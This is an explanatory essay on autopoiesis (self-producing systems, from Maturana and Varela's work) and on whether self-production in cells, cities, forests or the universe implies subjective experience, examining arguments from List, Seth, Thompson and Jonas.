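# Autopoietic systems and whether ecosystems, societies or the universe could have subjective experience

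## What it would mean for a society or an ecosystem to have experience

An autopoietic system continually produces its own parts, including the boundary that separates it from its surroundings. A living cell is the standard example. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term in the early 1970s to describe what distinguishes living things from other things, and later writers applied it to ecosystems, the Earth and human societies. Some thinkers have also proposed that these larger systems, or the universe itself, might have experiences of their own. Biologists and social scientists can study whether a forest or a nation produces itself as a cell does, but why a thing that produces itself should feel anything is a question for the philosophy of mind.

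### Subjective experience

A thing has subjective experience if there is something it is like to be that thing. The phrase comes from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote in 1974 that "there is something that it is like to be" a conscious organism. A person drinking coffee tastes its bitterness, but nearly everyone assumes that the cup tastes nothing. An experience need not involve emotion or thought, and a vague sense of warmth would count. "Consciousness" here means only having experience in this sense.

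Other writers use the word more loosely. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, the philosopher List (2015) distinguishes consciousness as experience from consciousness as awareness, by which he means having information available, attending to it and being able to report it. "Sentience" usually means the capacity to feel, including feeling things as pleasant or unpleasant. But some researchers use it for responsiveness that need not involve feeling, so the neuroscientist Seth avoids the term in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*.

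Experience is easy to confuse with four other properties, one of which is intelligence. Intelligence concerns what a system can do, and Seth borrows a definition of it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A phone's route planner has a narrow sort of intelligence. It can find a way around a traffic jam faster than the driver could, but few people suppose that it feels anything. The driver has experiences even while lying in the bath and solving no problems.

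List defines an agent by its structure, as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would have them be, and a capacity to act on the two together. A household thermostat just about qualifies, since it registers the temperature, has a target and switches the heating on when the temperature falls below the target. List adds that there is little to gain from describing a thermostat as an agent when a mechanical explanation is available.

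Cognition has a special meaning in the literature on autopoiesis. *Biology of Cognition* (Maturana, 1970) defines a cognitive system as one that can "act with relevance to the maintenance of itself", which includes organisms without a nervous system. One of its examples is a cell that absorbs a molecule and so starts an enzymatic process. By that standard, yeast in bread dough is cognitive when it takes in sugar and begins to break it down, but the definition does not imply that yeast has subjective experience.

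Finally, life can continue when experience stops, as it does in a patient under deep general anaesthesia. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth describes consciousness as the difference between normal wakefulness and the oblivion of such anaesthesia.

Some of these examples are stronger than others. The patient wakes up and reports remembering nothing, which is evidence of having had no experience but not proof, because the patient could have forgotten it. Nobody can ask the yeast or the thermostat, so their lack of experience is only a presumption, though a common one. The examples do show that the words have different meanings, and that anyone who infers experience from intelligence, agency, cognition or life needs to give a reason. There may be good reasons. Seth himself allows that some forms of experience might need a corresponding form of intelligence. To feel regret rather than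 just disappointment, a creature plausibly has to be able to reason about the future consequences of its actions and decide between competing plans.

### Four claims about a city in mourning

Suppose that a ferry sinks and that most of the dead came from one port city. Shops close, a crowd gathers on the harbour front at dusk, and the newspapers report that the city is in mourning. Someone who repeats the phrase could have any of these claims in mind:

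- The members of the city have experiences: thousands of residents are grieving.
- The city is alive.
- The city is cognitive: it acts in ways that bear on its own continued existence.
- The city has experience of its own: there is something it is like to be the city, over and above what it is like to be each resident.

The residents plainly grieve, and many of them may also feel that the grief is "ours" and not only "mine". The philosopher Margaret Gilbert has written about such "feelings of unity" in social groups, but List sets them aside because they are still feelings that individual people have. What the residents do together, such as holding a vigil on the harbour front, can also be explained without a group mind. Similarly, when two people carry a piano downstairs, both have intentions about the piano, and an observer can explain what they do without supposing a third mind that belongs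 to the pair.

Whether a city is alive depends on what counts as life. It takes in food and fuel, gets rid of waste, repairs its streets and replaces residents who die or leave, though a biologist might say this only resembles life. Even if a city is fully alive, that would not show that it has experience, because a patient under anaesthesia is also fully alive and apparently has none.

There is a fair case that a city can think. After a ferry sinks, for example, a city council may suspend the ferry company's licence, order an inspection of every hull in the harbour and move money from the summer festival to the rescue service. List holds that organized groups such as firms, courts and states can literally have beliefs, purposes and awareness, since all three are matters of how a system functions. He also finds a sense in which a group can sleep. When his university goes on vacation, the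 offices close, the email servers send automatic replies, and the institution responds only to an emergency, such as a scandal in the press. Several philosophers accept that groups can think but doubt that they can have experiences. Georg Theiner, for example, finds it implausible that a group could have the collective equivalent of a headache.

The remaining claim, that the city itself has experience, does not follow from the grief of its residents. Even if forty thousand people grieve, we need a further premise to conclude that the city also has a grief of its own. A whole often lacks something that all its members have, as a city lacks a pulse. *Panpsychism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a relevant example for a different purpose. The fact that there is a party at someone's house consists wholly in the fact that certain people are dancing, drinking and so on. Similarly,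 the newspaper's report that the city is mourning is true, and the residents' grief and conduct are enough to make it true.

One could object that a human mind may itself consist of many smaller experiences that somehow combine. Anyone who argues this must explain which collections of experiences combine and which do not, since the experiences of the shoppers in a supermarket presumably do not combine into a larger one.

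A whole could also have experience that its members do not share. If the city did have experience, it need not be grief, or anything its residents would recognize. In an ecosystem, the members may have little experience themselves. A peat bog is largely moss and microbes, so a person who thinks the bog feels something can hardly be relying on the feelings of its parts.

Most people resist the idea of group experience, but it is hard to say how much that resistance should count. List cites a 2007 study in which Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz found participants much readier to attribute intentions to groups than feelings. He also cites later work by Bryce Huebner and colleagues suggesting that this intuition is partly culture-specific. Huebner has also argued that it is just as hard to imagine a mass of neurons, skin, blood and bone being conscious, yet such a mass evidently can be.

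### The argument from self-production

The theory of autopoiesis offers a way to reach the claim about the city's own experience without going through the residents' feelings at all. It runs as follows, where "the whole" may be a city, a forest or the Earth:

1. The whole is autopoietic.
2. Whatever is autopoietic is cognitive, in the sense that it acts in ways that bear on its own continued existence.
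3. Whatever is cognitive in that sense has experience.
4. So the whole has experience.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true and "cognitive" has the same meaning throughout, but the meaning can easily shift. In everyday speech, a cognitive being thinks and perceives, so it sounds natural enough to say that it has experience. But premise (2) is plausible only in Maturana's much less demanding sense of "cognitive", which covers yeast. In that sense, premise (3) implies that yeast has experience, which is a bold claim.

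A critic can reject any one of the premises while accepting the other two. Against premise (1), a critic might object that a city builds its streets and passes its bylaws but does not produce the people who live in it. Maturana was more willing to include collectives. In his 1970 essay, where he writes of circular, self-referring systems, he describes a honey bee colony as having its own circular organization, built on that of the bees, which is in turn built on that of their cells. A little later he lists nations alongside insect societies as higher-order self-referring systems, but he mentions nations only in passing and does not show that a nation qualifies.

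Premise (2) comes from a sentence in the same essay, "Living systems are cognitive systems". That sentence is about living systems, so applying it to all autopoietic systems requires assuming either that everything self-producing is alive or that self-production alone is what makes a cell cognitive. Someone could accept that a nation produces itself and still doubt both assumptions. A system might, for instance, regenerate its parts by a fixed routine and never adjust that routine to the conditions it meets.

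Premise (3) is the weakest of the three as it stands, because Maturana's definition of cognition does not include feeling. In *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, the philosopher Thompson (2022) examines the question from the enactive approach, a tradition sympathetic to the premise, which traces the mind back to the self-maintaining activity of living bodies. On that approach, organisms respond to things as good or bad for them, as when a bacterium swims towards sugar. Thompson thinks one can make a plausible case from this that all organisms feel, but he finds a "conceptual and inferential gap" between responding to what is good or bad and feeling it as pleasant or unpleasant. He also judges the rival view, that only animals feel, inconclusive. The step from cognition to feeling is at least as uncertain for a city as it is for a bacterium.

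Seth gives another reason to separate premise (3) from the rest. He defends what he calls biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. Someone who agrees with him can accept that a forest is alive and cognitive and still deny that it feels anything.

### Materialism, functionalism and panpsychism

Rejecting a premise defeats the argument but leaves its conclusion undecided, because large systems could have experience in two other ways, neither of which depends on autopoiesis.

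One approach begins with how a system works. Materialism, or physicalism, is the thesis that everything is physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* also puts it as everything supervening on the physical, meaning that two worlds could not differ in any respect without differing physically. The encyclopedia's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the doctrine that what makes something a mental state of a certain type is the role it plays in a system, whatever it is made of. A functionalist would therefore not rule out experience in a city just because it consists of people and offices rather than neurons, but would ask whether it has the right organization. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

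Materialists need not be functionalists, and some think biology matters to whether a system has experience. People who reject materialism still face the issue. List describes a kind of dualist who thinks experience accompanies certain functional states only because of a law of nature, which could have been different. That dualist still has to find out which states the law covers and whether a city has any of them.

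The other route begins from the nature of the universe. Panpsychism is the view that mentality is fundamental and present throughout the natural world, but it does not imply that a city has experience. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a panpsychist can hold that a rock's fundamental parts have some very simple experience and that the rock has none, and could say the same of a city. Another version, cosmopsychism, holds that the universe is a single conscious subject from which other subjects derive.

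### Why the question bears on machines

List uses the term "bridge principle" for a statement of the functional conditions under which a system has experience. Most of the candidates he considers have consequences for both groups and machines. If agency or cognition is enough, then firms and robots have experience, and so do thermostats if they count as agents. If experience requires a living brain like a mammal's, neither firms nor robots have it. If any information processing is enough, experience is almost everywhere, including in firms and thermostats. Requiring a certain level of complexity could exclude thermostats, but List objects that someone would then have to say where the threshold lies and why; a threshold at human language, for example, would also exclude dogs.

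He proposes testing such principles on clear cases. A good principle should systematically count humans, chimpanzees and dogs as conscious and exclude tables, chairs and combustion engines. Cities and computers cannot serve as tests because their consciousness is in dispute. Their status has to be decided by a principle already supported by the clear cases, and anyone who adopts a principle because they like its answer about machines has to accept its answer about cities too.

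Whether a system has experience can affect how it should be treated. Seth writes that conscious AI systems would have moral status, might suffer and might have rights. He adds that if people gave rights to machines that feel nothing, they might be unable to switch them off. List thinks that a lack of experience in groups would support a difference in normative status between groups and individual people.

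Premises (2) and (3) together make self-production a sufficient condition for experience. A chatbot running on a server does not produce its own parts, but it might still have experience on some other ground. Seth's biological naturalism makes life a necessary condition for experience. If he is right, the chatbot has no experience, and a city that turned out to be alive might or might not have any.

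## Autopoiesis: what a self-producing system is

### Where the idea came from

Whether a city or a forest is autopoietic, as premise (1) of the argument from self-production claims, depends on what the word means. Maturana came to the idea through teaching general biology to medical students at the University of Chile in the 1960s. They kept asking him what all living things have had in common since life began. He could list features such as reproduction, heredity and growth. But as he recalls in his introduction to Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), he could not tell when the list was complete without already knowing what a living system was.

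The cognitive scientist Randall Beer, in *A Factory that Makes Itself*, sorts most scientific answers to "what is life?" into lists of ingredients and lists of characteristics. Maturana instead looked for a way of arranging processes that would explain the characteristics regardless of the ingredients. By 1969 he was describing living systems by the circular way they produce their own components. Varela, his student and colleague, suggested that they state this more formally, and the resulting essay appeared in Chile in 1972. The name came from a conversation with a friend about Don Quixote, who has to choose between the path of arms (*praxis*, or action) and the path of letters (*poiesis*, or creation). Maturana was pleased to have a word with no history, which he formed by adding the Greek for "self" to *poiesis*.

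### Self-production and self-distinction

Maturana and Varela define an autopoietic machine as a network of processes that produces components. By "machine" they mean only that relations among the parts explain what the system does, without any vital force. The components must "continuously regenerate and realize the network of processes" that produced them, and they must make the system "a concrete unity in the space in which they (the components) exist" by marking out where the network operates. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a later enactive theorist, calls these two conditions self-production and self-distinction.

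A bacterium meets both. It takes in sugar and other nutrients through its membrane, and its enzymes break them down. The cell uses some of the products and energy to make new enzymes and some to make lipids, the fatty molecules of the membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes and their raw materials close enough together to react. If something tears the membrane open, the contents drift apart and the reactions stop. If a drug blocks lipid production, the membrane eventually fails and the reactions stop as well.

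A cell keeps replacing its molecules but remains the same cell. Maturana and Varela explain this by distinguishing organization from structure. A system's organization is the set of relations among its components that makes it the kind of system it is. Its structure is the actual components and all the actual relations between them. When a yeast cell switches from one sugar to another, it makes different enzymes, so its structure changes, but its organization stays the same because the network still regenerates itself. If boiling water bursts the cell, its organization is lost and only the remains of a cell are left. Maturana admits that he and Varela were only beginning to see this distinction when they wrote the 1972 essay and did not always keep the two terms apart.

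A system's organization is operationally closed when every process in the system both enables and is enabled by other processes in it. In a cell, for example, lipid production depends on enzymes, and making enzymes depends on an intact membrane. Operationally closed systems are still open to matter and energy, as Briscoe and Dini (2010) point out in *Towards Autopoietic Computing*, and a cell would starve if it were shut off from its surroundings. In *The Nature of Organization in Living Systems*, Márquez-Zacarías, Ortiz-Muñoz and Bingham (2025) describe living systems as "thermodynamically open but closed in their organization".

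Maturana and Varela claim that autopoietic machines have no inputs or outputs. They mean that outside events only trigger changes in a cell, and that the cell's own make-up determines which changes follow. For example, the same salt water can kill one microbe and suit another.

Maturana and Varela contrast autopoietic systems with allopoietic ones, which produce something other than themselves. A car factory, for example, makes cars, but other firms make its walls and robots. Maturana and Varela accept that a brewer can also describe yeast as a device that turns sugar into alcohol, but this description leaves out that the yeast keeps producing itself.

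### Homeostasis, self-organization and reproduction

Autopoiesis is a narrower property than homeostasis. A homeostatic system keeps some variable within limits, as the human body keeps its temperature near 37 degrees. Maturana and Varela count autopoietic systems as homeostatic systems that hold their own organization constant. A thermostat is homeostatic but not autopoietic, because it keeps a room's temperature steady but does not replace its own worn contacts.

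Self-organization is order that arises from local interactions, without anyone arranging it. For example, a thin layer of oil heated from below may form a regular pattern of rising and sinking columns called Bénard cells. Rennard (2004), in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, classes Bénard cells as autopoietic and argues that autopoiesis therefore cannot define life, since the cells are clearly inert. This classification looks mistaken, because convection moves the oil molecules but doesn't produce them.

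Autopoiesis also does not require reproduction, since a system has to exist as a unit before it can make another. Most mules are sterile, yet a mule's body produces itself as thoroughly as a horse's does. A system can also reproduce without being autopoietic, as a computer worm does when it copies itself across a network without maintaining any of the machines it runs on.

### The 1974 computer model

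Varela, Maturana and Uribe's *Autopoiesis* (1974), the first English paper on the subject, included a computer simulation intended as a minimal autopoietic system. It runs on a two-dimensional grid whose squares can hold three kinds of particle, called substrate, catalyst and link. When two substrate particles come next to a catalyst, they fuse into a link. Links bond into chains, and each link has some chance of decaying back into substrate. Substrate can pass through a chain, but the catalyst and the links cannot.

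Sometimes a chain closes into a ring around the catalyst. Substrate then seeps in, and the catalyst turns it into new links, which cannot get out. When a link in the ring decays, a loose one can drift in and fill the gap. The ring corresponds to a cell's membrane, and link production corresponds to its metabolism.

More than twenty years later, Barry McMullin (1997) studied the published algorithm in order to rebuild the model, and found significant discrepancies between the algorithm and the published results. McMullin and Varela (1997) traced these to a rule that was in the original program but missing from the 1974 paper, which they call chain-based bond inhibition. They rediscovered it only by studying unpublished source code for an early version. The rule stops a loose link from bonding while it is next to a chain. Without this rule, the loose links inside the ring soon bond to one another,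 and too few remain free to repair a break. With it, their new version produced self-maintaining rings that formed spontaneously and persisted.

Briscoe and Dini conclude from the episode that the ring's closure was an artefact of the programming. That seems too harsh. Leaving a rule out of a scientific report is a serious fault, but like the published rules, this one concerns only adjacent particles, and it contains no instruction to repair the ring. They also repeat an argument by Juan Carlos Letelier and colleagues that no Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can simulate an autopoietic system, because such a system creates an unpredictable number of new states. As stated, this is unconvincing, because a Turing machine has an unlimited tape and can also pass through an unpredictable number of configurations. Briscoe and Dini themselves say that the claim is difficult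 to prove from the theory of autopoiesis alone.

It is unclear whether the repaired model is autopoietic. The blog post *keywords spatial, autopoiesis* (2002) quotes McMullin as doubting that even this system, which its inventors designed as an example of autopoiesis, properly qualifies. The catalyst is an obvious weak point, because nothing in the simulation produces one.

### The six-point key

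In the same 1974 paper, Varela, Maturana and Uribe set out a six-point key for deciding whether a unit is autopoietic. Whitaker (2001), in *Autopoiesis Checklist*, reproduces it with page references and warns that it is more concise than clear. In condensed form, the points are:

1. The unit has identifiable boundaries.
2. The unit has components.
3. The unit is mechanistic, meaning that the properties of its components allow the relations that determine how those components interact and change.
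4. The components of the boundary form it "through preferential neighborhood relations and interactions between themselves".
5. Interactions among the unit's components produce the components of the boundary, either from earlier components or from materials that enter through the boundary.
6. Interactions among the unit's components also produce all its other components, and any that they do not produce are necessary, permanent parts of the production of others.

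A unit that fails at any point is not autopoietic, and the test stops there. Point 6 is awkwardly worded. It seems to allow a part such as the catalyst, which is permanent and which the production of links depends on. But the sentence about failure, as Whitaker quotes it, excludes any unit with components that its own components have not produced, or with components that do not help to produce others. The test is probably meant to allow an unproduced part only if it is permanent and the production of other parts depends on it. The ring passes on that reading but fails if the sentence about failure is taken literally.

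| Point | Candle flame | Virus particle | Bacterium | Animal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Identifiable boundary | Yes, roughly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Components | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Mechanistic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Boundary held together by its own parts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Boundary parts produced by the unit | – | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Other parts produced by the unit | – | – | Yes | Yes, on a tolerant reading |

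The flame partly sustains itself, because its heat turns wax into vapour, and the vapour burns and supplies more heat. But the edge of the flame is only the region where the vapour meets enough oxygen to burn, and it has no parts that hold together. This edge is real whoever is looking at it, but so is the edge of a shadow, and point 4 requires a boundary whose parts maintain it. Circular chemistry is also not enough for life. Steve Battle gives the example of an explosion, a runaway chain reaction in which each step sets off more.

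A virus particle has a proper shell of proteins that fit together. It fails at point 5 because the machinery of an infected cell made those proteins, and the particle makes nothing. One could apply the key to the infected cell instead, but that is a different unit, and most of its productive machinery belongs to the cell rather than the virus.

In the bacterium, lipids line up in a double layer because their tails repel water, which satisfies point 4. The bacterium's enzymes make those lipids and most of its other molecules. The test has to be applied with some leniency to water and mineral salts, which the bacterium takes in ready-made. A mature human red blood cell, by contrast, fails point 6 because it has lost its nucleus and cannot make new proteins. It still circulates for about four months, and most people would call it alive.

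Whether an animal passes the test depends on what its components are. If they are cells, it largely passes. Cells in the lower layers of the skin divide and replace the surface, and even neurons that last a lifetime came from cell divisions in the embryo. But hair and tooth enamel produce no other components, so a very strict reader would have to fail the animal at point 6. Few people would accept that having fur stops a dog from being self-producing. Some tolerance therefore seems reasonable, but anyone arguing that a forest or a city is autopoietic can ask for the same tolerance.

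The animal's cells are also autopoietic. Maturana and Varela accept that an autopoietic system can be a component of a larger system without its own autopoiesis changing. So people and trees could be parts of a larger self-producing system even though they produce themselves.

### Adaptivity and precariousness

Maturana and Varela held that autopoiesis in physical space is necessary and sufficient for life. Several later authors agree that it is necessary but deny that it is sufficient. Michel Bitbol and Pier Luigi Luisi argued this in 2004 by comparing a microbe with a vesicle, a microscopic bubble with a membrane of soap-like molecules. Such a vesicle can take up a raw material and convert it into more membrane, so in a minimal way it produces itself. But it cannot change its chemistry to use a new kind of molecule, as a microbe often can.

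Paul Bourgine and John Stewart reached a similar view in the same year, using a mathematical model of a minimal autopoietic system. They called a system cognitive if what it senses triggers actions that keep it viable, and argued that a system can be autopoietic without being cognitive. They proposed that a system with both properties is alive.

In 2005 Di Paolo gave a general account of what was missing. Autopoiesis is all or nothing, since the network either continues or falls apart. A cell that repairs its membrane at a fixed rate survives only while damage comes more slowly than repair. It meets Maturana and Varela's definition until it bursts, yet it never responds to its worsening situation. Di Paolo proposed a further condition, adaptivity, which means that a system regulates its own states in relation to the limits beyond which it would fall apart. An adaptive cell reacts differently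 to changes that take it towards those limits and changes that take it away, and can do so before it reaches them.

The usual example is bacteria swimming towards food. *Escherichia coli* swims in a fairly straight line for a second or so and then tumbles, which leaves it pointing in a new direction. As it swims, it compares the present concentration of certain chemicals with the concentration a few seconds earlier. If the concentration is rising, it tumbles less often, so on average it moves towards the source. A bacterium in a dilute patch of sugar behaves differently from one in a richer patch, even though it is not yet dying.

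In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food. Its receptors respond to signs of food whether or not the cell benefits, and evolution explains why those signs are usually reliable. Di Paolo's condition is compatible with this because it requires a system to regulate itself only in some circumstances.

Maturana and Varela describe autopoietic machines as compensating for perturbations, so a defender could reply that adaptivity was there from the start. But compensation need not involve regulation. A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back when nudged, without monitoring anything. Adaptivity also helps a little with another of Rennard's objections, that a system cannot be semi-autopoietic, whereas life presumably emerged from non-living chemistry by degrees. Systems can be more or less adaptive, though this does not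 explain how self-production could come about gradually.

Enactive theorists have also added the condition of precariousness, which means that a system's processes would run down or stop without support from the rest of the system. The enzymes in a cell break down, and only the cell's own activity replaces them. A granite boulder, by contrast, can last ten thousand years without doing anything to preserve itself. A flame is precarious too, so precariousness is not enough without the other conditions.

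Maturana and Varela came close to this idea when they wrote that the relations of production vanish if the processes stop. But they left energy out of the definition and assumed that any system whose components can exist has the energy it needs. In *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, Bich and Arnellos think the theory is in most cases compatible with attention to thermodynamics, adaptive interaction and the instability of living systems. They may well be right, but a theory can be compatible with a condition without including it, so anyone who thinks things matter to an organism because it could die has reason to state precariousness as a separate condition.

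### Molecules or any medium

Nobody has settled whether the components of an autopoietic system must be molecules, and Maturana and Varela's writings contain support for both answers. They assume that all living systems share one organization "whichever the nature of their components", and they hold that many different structures can realize the same organization. Their definition mentions the space in which the components exist but doesn't require it to be physical. When they equate autopoiesis with life, however, they specify autopoiesis in physical space. Rennard takes this to mean that living systems must have a metabolism. On this reading, some things, possibly including societies, could be autopoietic without being alive.

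Varela came to favour a narrow use. In *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), he kept "autopoiesis" for systems that literally produce components and have a boundary in space, and he used a broader notion of closure for other autonomous systems. In an account of his work on the website Edge, he again links autopoiesis to the organization of the cell and treats the nervous and immune systems separately. He was open to artificial life, though, and in *Patterns of Life* (1997) he described building artificial living things as a way to test rival claims about what life is. The case for the narrow use is that "production" and "boundary" have clear meanings in chemistry. Reactions turn some molecules into others, and a membrane stops them from drifting away. Outside chemistry, both words can easily become metaphors.

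Beer has carefully explored the broad use in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life*, which examines a pattern called a glider in autopoietic terms. The Game of Life is a grid of squares, each of which switches on or off at every step according to how many of its neighbours are on. A glider consists of five "on" squares that change their arrangement and, after four steps, regain their original shape one square further along the diagonal. The glider moves across the grid although none of the squares do. The pattern is precarious in a sense, because a lone "on" square goes off at the next step. But a glider does nothing to avoid a collision that will destroy it, so it is not adaptive. Beer also uses gliders in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* to study how autopoietic entities might arise, multiply and die out, and he presents them as a toy model with definite limits.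 Gaul (2025) continues this work in *Biological Organisation and Viability* with a theory of autopoiesis in cellular and other automata.

The broad use of the term can become very loose. In *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis*, Connor and Defant (2026) present a mathematical system that they regard as the first provable case of autopoiesis in computation. Its "perspectives" respond to random signals, and each adjusts its later responses according to how far it was from the group's average. Connor and Defant prove that the adjustments settle into a stable statistical pattern and that the signals cancel out of them. They argue that the system is therefore closed in its organization. But the equations update only the adjustments, while the perspectives and their competencies stay the same. The system does not resemble a network that makes its own parts, and its equations contain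 no boundary components.

The narrow test would be hard for a city or a forest to pass, since it would have to make its physical components and maintain a physical boundary. The broad test is easier because it allows other kinds of components, such as the communications that, according to the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, make up societies. But passing the broad test proves less, since a society could pass it without being alive, and premise (2) rests on a statement about living systems.

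## Whether self-production is enough for feeling

The argument from self-production is strongest for a single organism. A bacterium is a standard example of an autopoietic system, so premise (1) is secure. The argument then depends on premise (2), that whatever produces itself is cognitive, and premise (3), that whatever is cognitive has experience. If these premises fail for a bacterium, they can hardly support the conclusion that a forest has experience.

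### Cognition as self-maintenance

Maturana reached premise (2) through the idea of prediction. A living system passes through a cycle of internal states, and each state needs certain outside conditions before the next can follow. Yeast that has used up its sugar needs more, so its cycle continues only if its surroundings keep providing it. Maturana says the cell's circular organization implies a prediction that an interaction that happened once will happen again. If the prediction fails, the cell disintegrates. The prediction concerns a class of interactions, since yeast needs sugar but no particular molecule of it.

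Maturana concludes that living systems are "inferential systems", and that a system's cognitive domain is the set of interactions it can undergo without losing its identity. A nervous system enlarges this domain. For example, it lets a cat respond to a bird and not just to the light that reaches its eyes. But in his view the nervous system "does not create cognition", which living systems already had.

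Maturana uses "prediction" broadly. A seed that sprouts during a warm week in March has, in his sense, predicted that no hard frost will follow, because a frost would kill it. The seed need not contain anything that represents frost. In the same sense, a candle flame predicts that there will be oxygen. Unlike the flame, a cell can adjust when conditions get worse, which is why Thompson notes that autopoiesis implies cognition only if it includes adaptivity. With that amendment, premise (2) is close to true by definition, because "cognitive" means so little here.

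The philosopher Margaret Boden objected that this usage confuses cognition with adaptation. Thompson (2004), in *Life and mind*, replied that every organism is adapted for as long as it survives, whereas cognition is the activity that keeps it alive. This separates the two ideas, but someone who dislikes the word "cognition" can call the activity self-regulation. Premise (3) then becomes the claim that whatever regulates itself has experience, which sounds much less obvious.

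Maturana and Varela did not assert premise (3), and Thompson observes that they never mention sentience in their original writings on autopoiesis. Maturana Romesín (2005) does discuss experience in *The origin and conservation of self-consciousness*, but he defines it as what we distinguish as happening to us and says that it involves self-consciousness, which he explains through the human way of living in language. Experience in this sense requires far more than experience in Nagel's sense. A dog with a thorn in its paw presumably feels it without describing itself as hurt, so we can learn little from Maturana's later account about whether a bacterium feels anything.

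### Concern, purpose and sense-making

Other thinkers, above all the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas, linked self-production to feeling. Jonas began with metabolism. Unlike a stone, which keeps the same matter, an organism lasts by exchanging its matter for new matter. Di Paolo explains that on Jonas's view this gives the organism a kind of freedom, because it does not depend on any particular collection of particles, and also a need, because it must always find more matter. The supply can fail, so the organism has to keep itself in existence. Jonas calls its stake in doing so "concern", and he thinks that even a single cell has some degree of inwardness. An early version of this view appears in the *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, where he writes of the organism's overwhelming interest in its own life-process.

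Jonas also explained how anyone could know this. "Life can be known only by life", he wrote. We know from our own case what it is to strive to stay alive, so we recognize that striving in other organisms. He thought a mind that knew only physics and mathematics would fail to see that a bacterium was alive. Critics have accused him of projecting human inwardness onto nature, a charge that *Encounter and Otherness* treats as partly misguided. Jonas may be right about how we recognize life, but this does not settle what the living thing feels. Perhaps only a creature that has been thirsty can fully understand what a wilting plant lacks, but the plant still might not feel thirsty.

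Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, combined Jonas's ideas with the theory of autopoiesis. Kant had argued that we can only make sense of organisms as "natural purposes", which organize themselves, but he would not say whether the purposes were really in nature. Weber and Varela say that they are, because an organism, by producing itself, acquires the purpose of maintaining its own identity. Things around it then acquire a meaning according to whether they help or hinder that purpose.

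This was a change of mind for Varela, who had earlier agreed with Maturana that living systems are purposeless. Thompson recalls pressing him about it by email. In June 1999 Varela was "still quite suspicious" of purposes, but by December he had accepted them. Thompson suggests the two views are compatible, since the definition of autopoiesis does not mention purposes but they can emerge when an actual organism deals with its environment. *Living systems* disagrees, arguing that the dynamics between organisms and their environments do not justify enactive theorists in using the language of purpose.

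Weber and Varela also write that a self-produced individual is "ipso facto a locus of sensation and agency". This doesn't follow, even if they are right about purposes. They describe subjectivity as the absolute interest that an organism takes in continuing to exist. A bacterium has subjectivity in that sense, but this is only a fact about how the bacterium is organized and what it does. They give no separate reason to think that the interest is felt.

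Varela's preferred term for responding to things as good or bad for oneself was "sense-making". For example, sucrose exists whether or not anything eats it, but it is food only for an organism that can metabolise it. Varela often said that "living is sense-making", though Thompson cannot recall him writing those exact words. In a 1987 conversation with the Dalai Lama, Varela said that an amoeba distinguishes what it likes from what it doesn't, and that "in that sense, there is sentience". But he would not credit it with consciousness of pain or pleasure.

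### The case that all organisms feel

This debate uses terms that the German biologist Ernst Haeckel set out in 1892. Panpsychism, which he favoured, attributes feeling to all matter, while biopsychism attributes it to all organisms. He used "zoopsychism" for the view that only the higher animals have a developed mental life, in which feeling and will are separate from each other. Thompson now uses the term for the view that animals are the only organisms that feel.

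Biopsychism has a stronger and a weaker version. In *Biopsychism, Minimal Life, and Sentience*, the abstract of a 2018 talk, Thompson described it as the thesis that all and only living systems are sentient. He dropped the "only" in his 2022 paper, because assessing it would mean deciding whether robots could be sentient. The weaker version, that all living systems are sentient, is the one that matters for premise (3).

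In the 2022 paper, Thompson constructs the best case he can for biopsychism from enactive principles. In condensed form, it runs:

- (a) A system that maintains itself in precarious conditions, and regulates itself accordingly, responds to things as good or bad for it. In other words, it makes sense of its surroundings.
- (b) Living cells are the simplest physical systems that do this.
- (c) Making sense of one's surroundings requires motivation, which means feeling drawn to some things and repelled by others, and affect, which means finding them pleasant or unpleasant.
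- (d) So every living thing feels.

Steps (a) and (b) are basic to the enactive approach, and Thompson accepts them. Step (c) is the problem. Human beings find that pursuing something involves feelings about it, but a bacterium might pursue sugar without having any.

Thompson doesn't think step (c) follows from the concepts alone, in the way that being unmarried follows from being a bachelor. We can suppose without contradiction that an organism responds to value, approaching what sustains it and avoiding what harms it, while feeling nothing.

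Alternatively, one could defend (c) as the best explanation of what organisms do. Doctors once inferred that viruses existed because something small enough to pass through their filters was making people ill. Similarly, if nobody could explain how bacteria behave without assuming they have feelings, that would be a reason to believe they do. But Thompson says the inference isn't compelling as long as an explanation without feeling seems possible.

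Thompson applies the same test to several other writers. Lynn Margulis and Dorion Sagan wrote in 1995 that every autopoietic cell is conscious, because it has some awareness of the world outside its membrane. This is true if "awareness" means responsiveness, but then it doesn't show that cells feel anything. Much talk of a "sentient" planet has the same problem. If "awareness" means feeling, Margulis and Sagan assert their claim without arguing for it. The philosopher Maxine Sheets-Johnstone holds that whatever moves itself is conscious, and infers that bacteria are. Thompson accepts that bacteria move themselves and may sense their own movement, but he asks why this should involve a feeling of selfhood.

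Thompson also considers a different kind of argument, which he used in earlier work and based on Jonas's claim that only life can know life. If we can understand something as alive only by drawing on our own experience, and that experience includes the feeling of being alive, perhaps we should extend the feeling to everything we understand this way. He still takes this argument seriously, but he makes a large concession on premise (3) by saying that the argument concerns what makes life intelligible to us and does not answer scientific questions, such as whether a swimming bacterium finds anything pleasant.

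### The case for animals only

Being alive may not be enough for feeling, and a nervous system might also be needed. Every creature that has told us about its feelings had a nervous system, which connects the parts of a many-celled body and coordinates sensing with movement.

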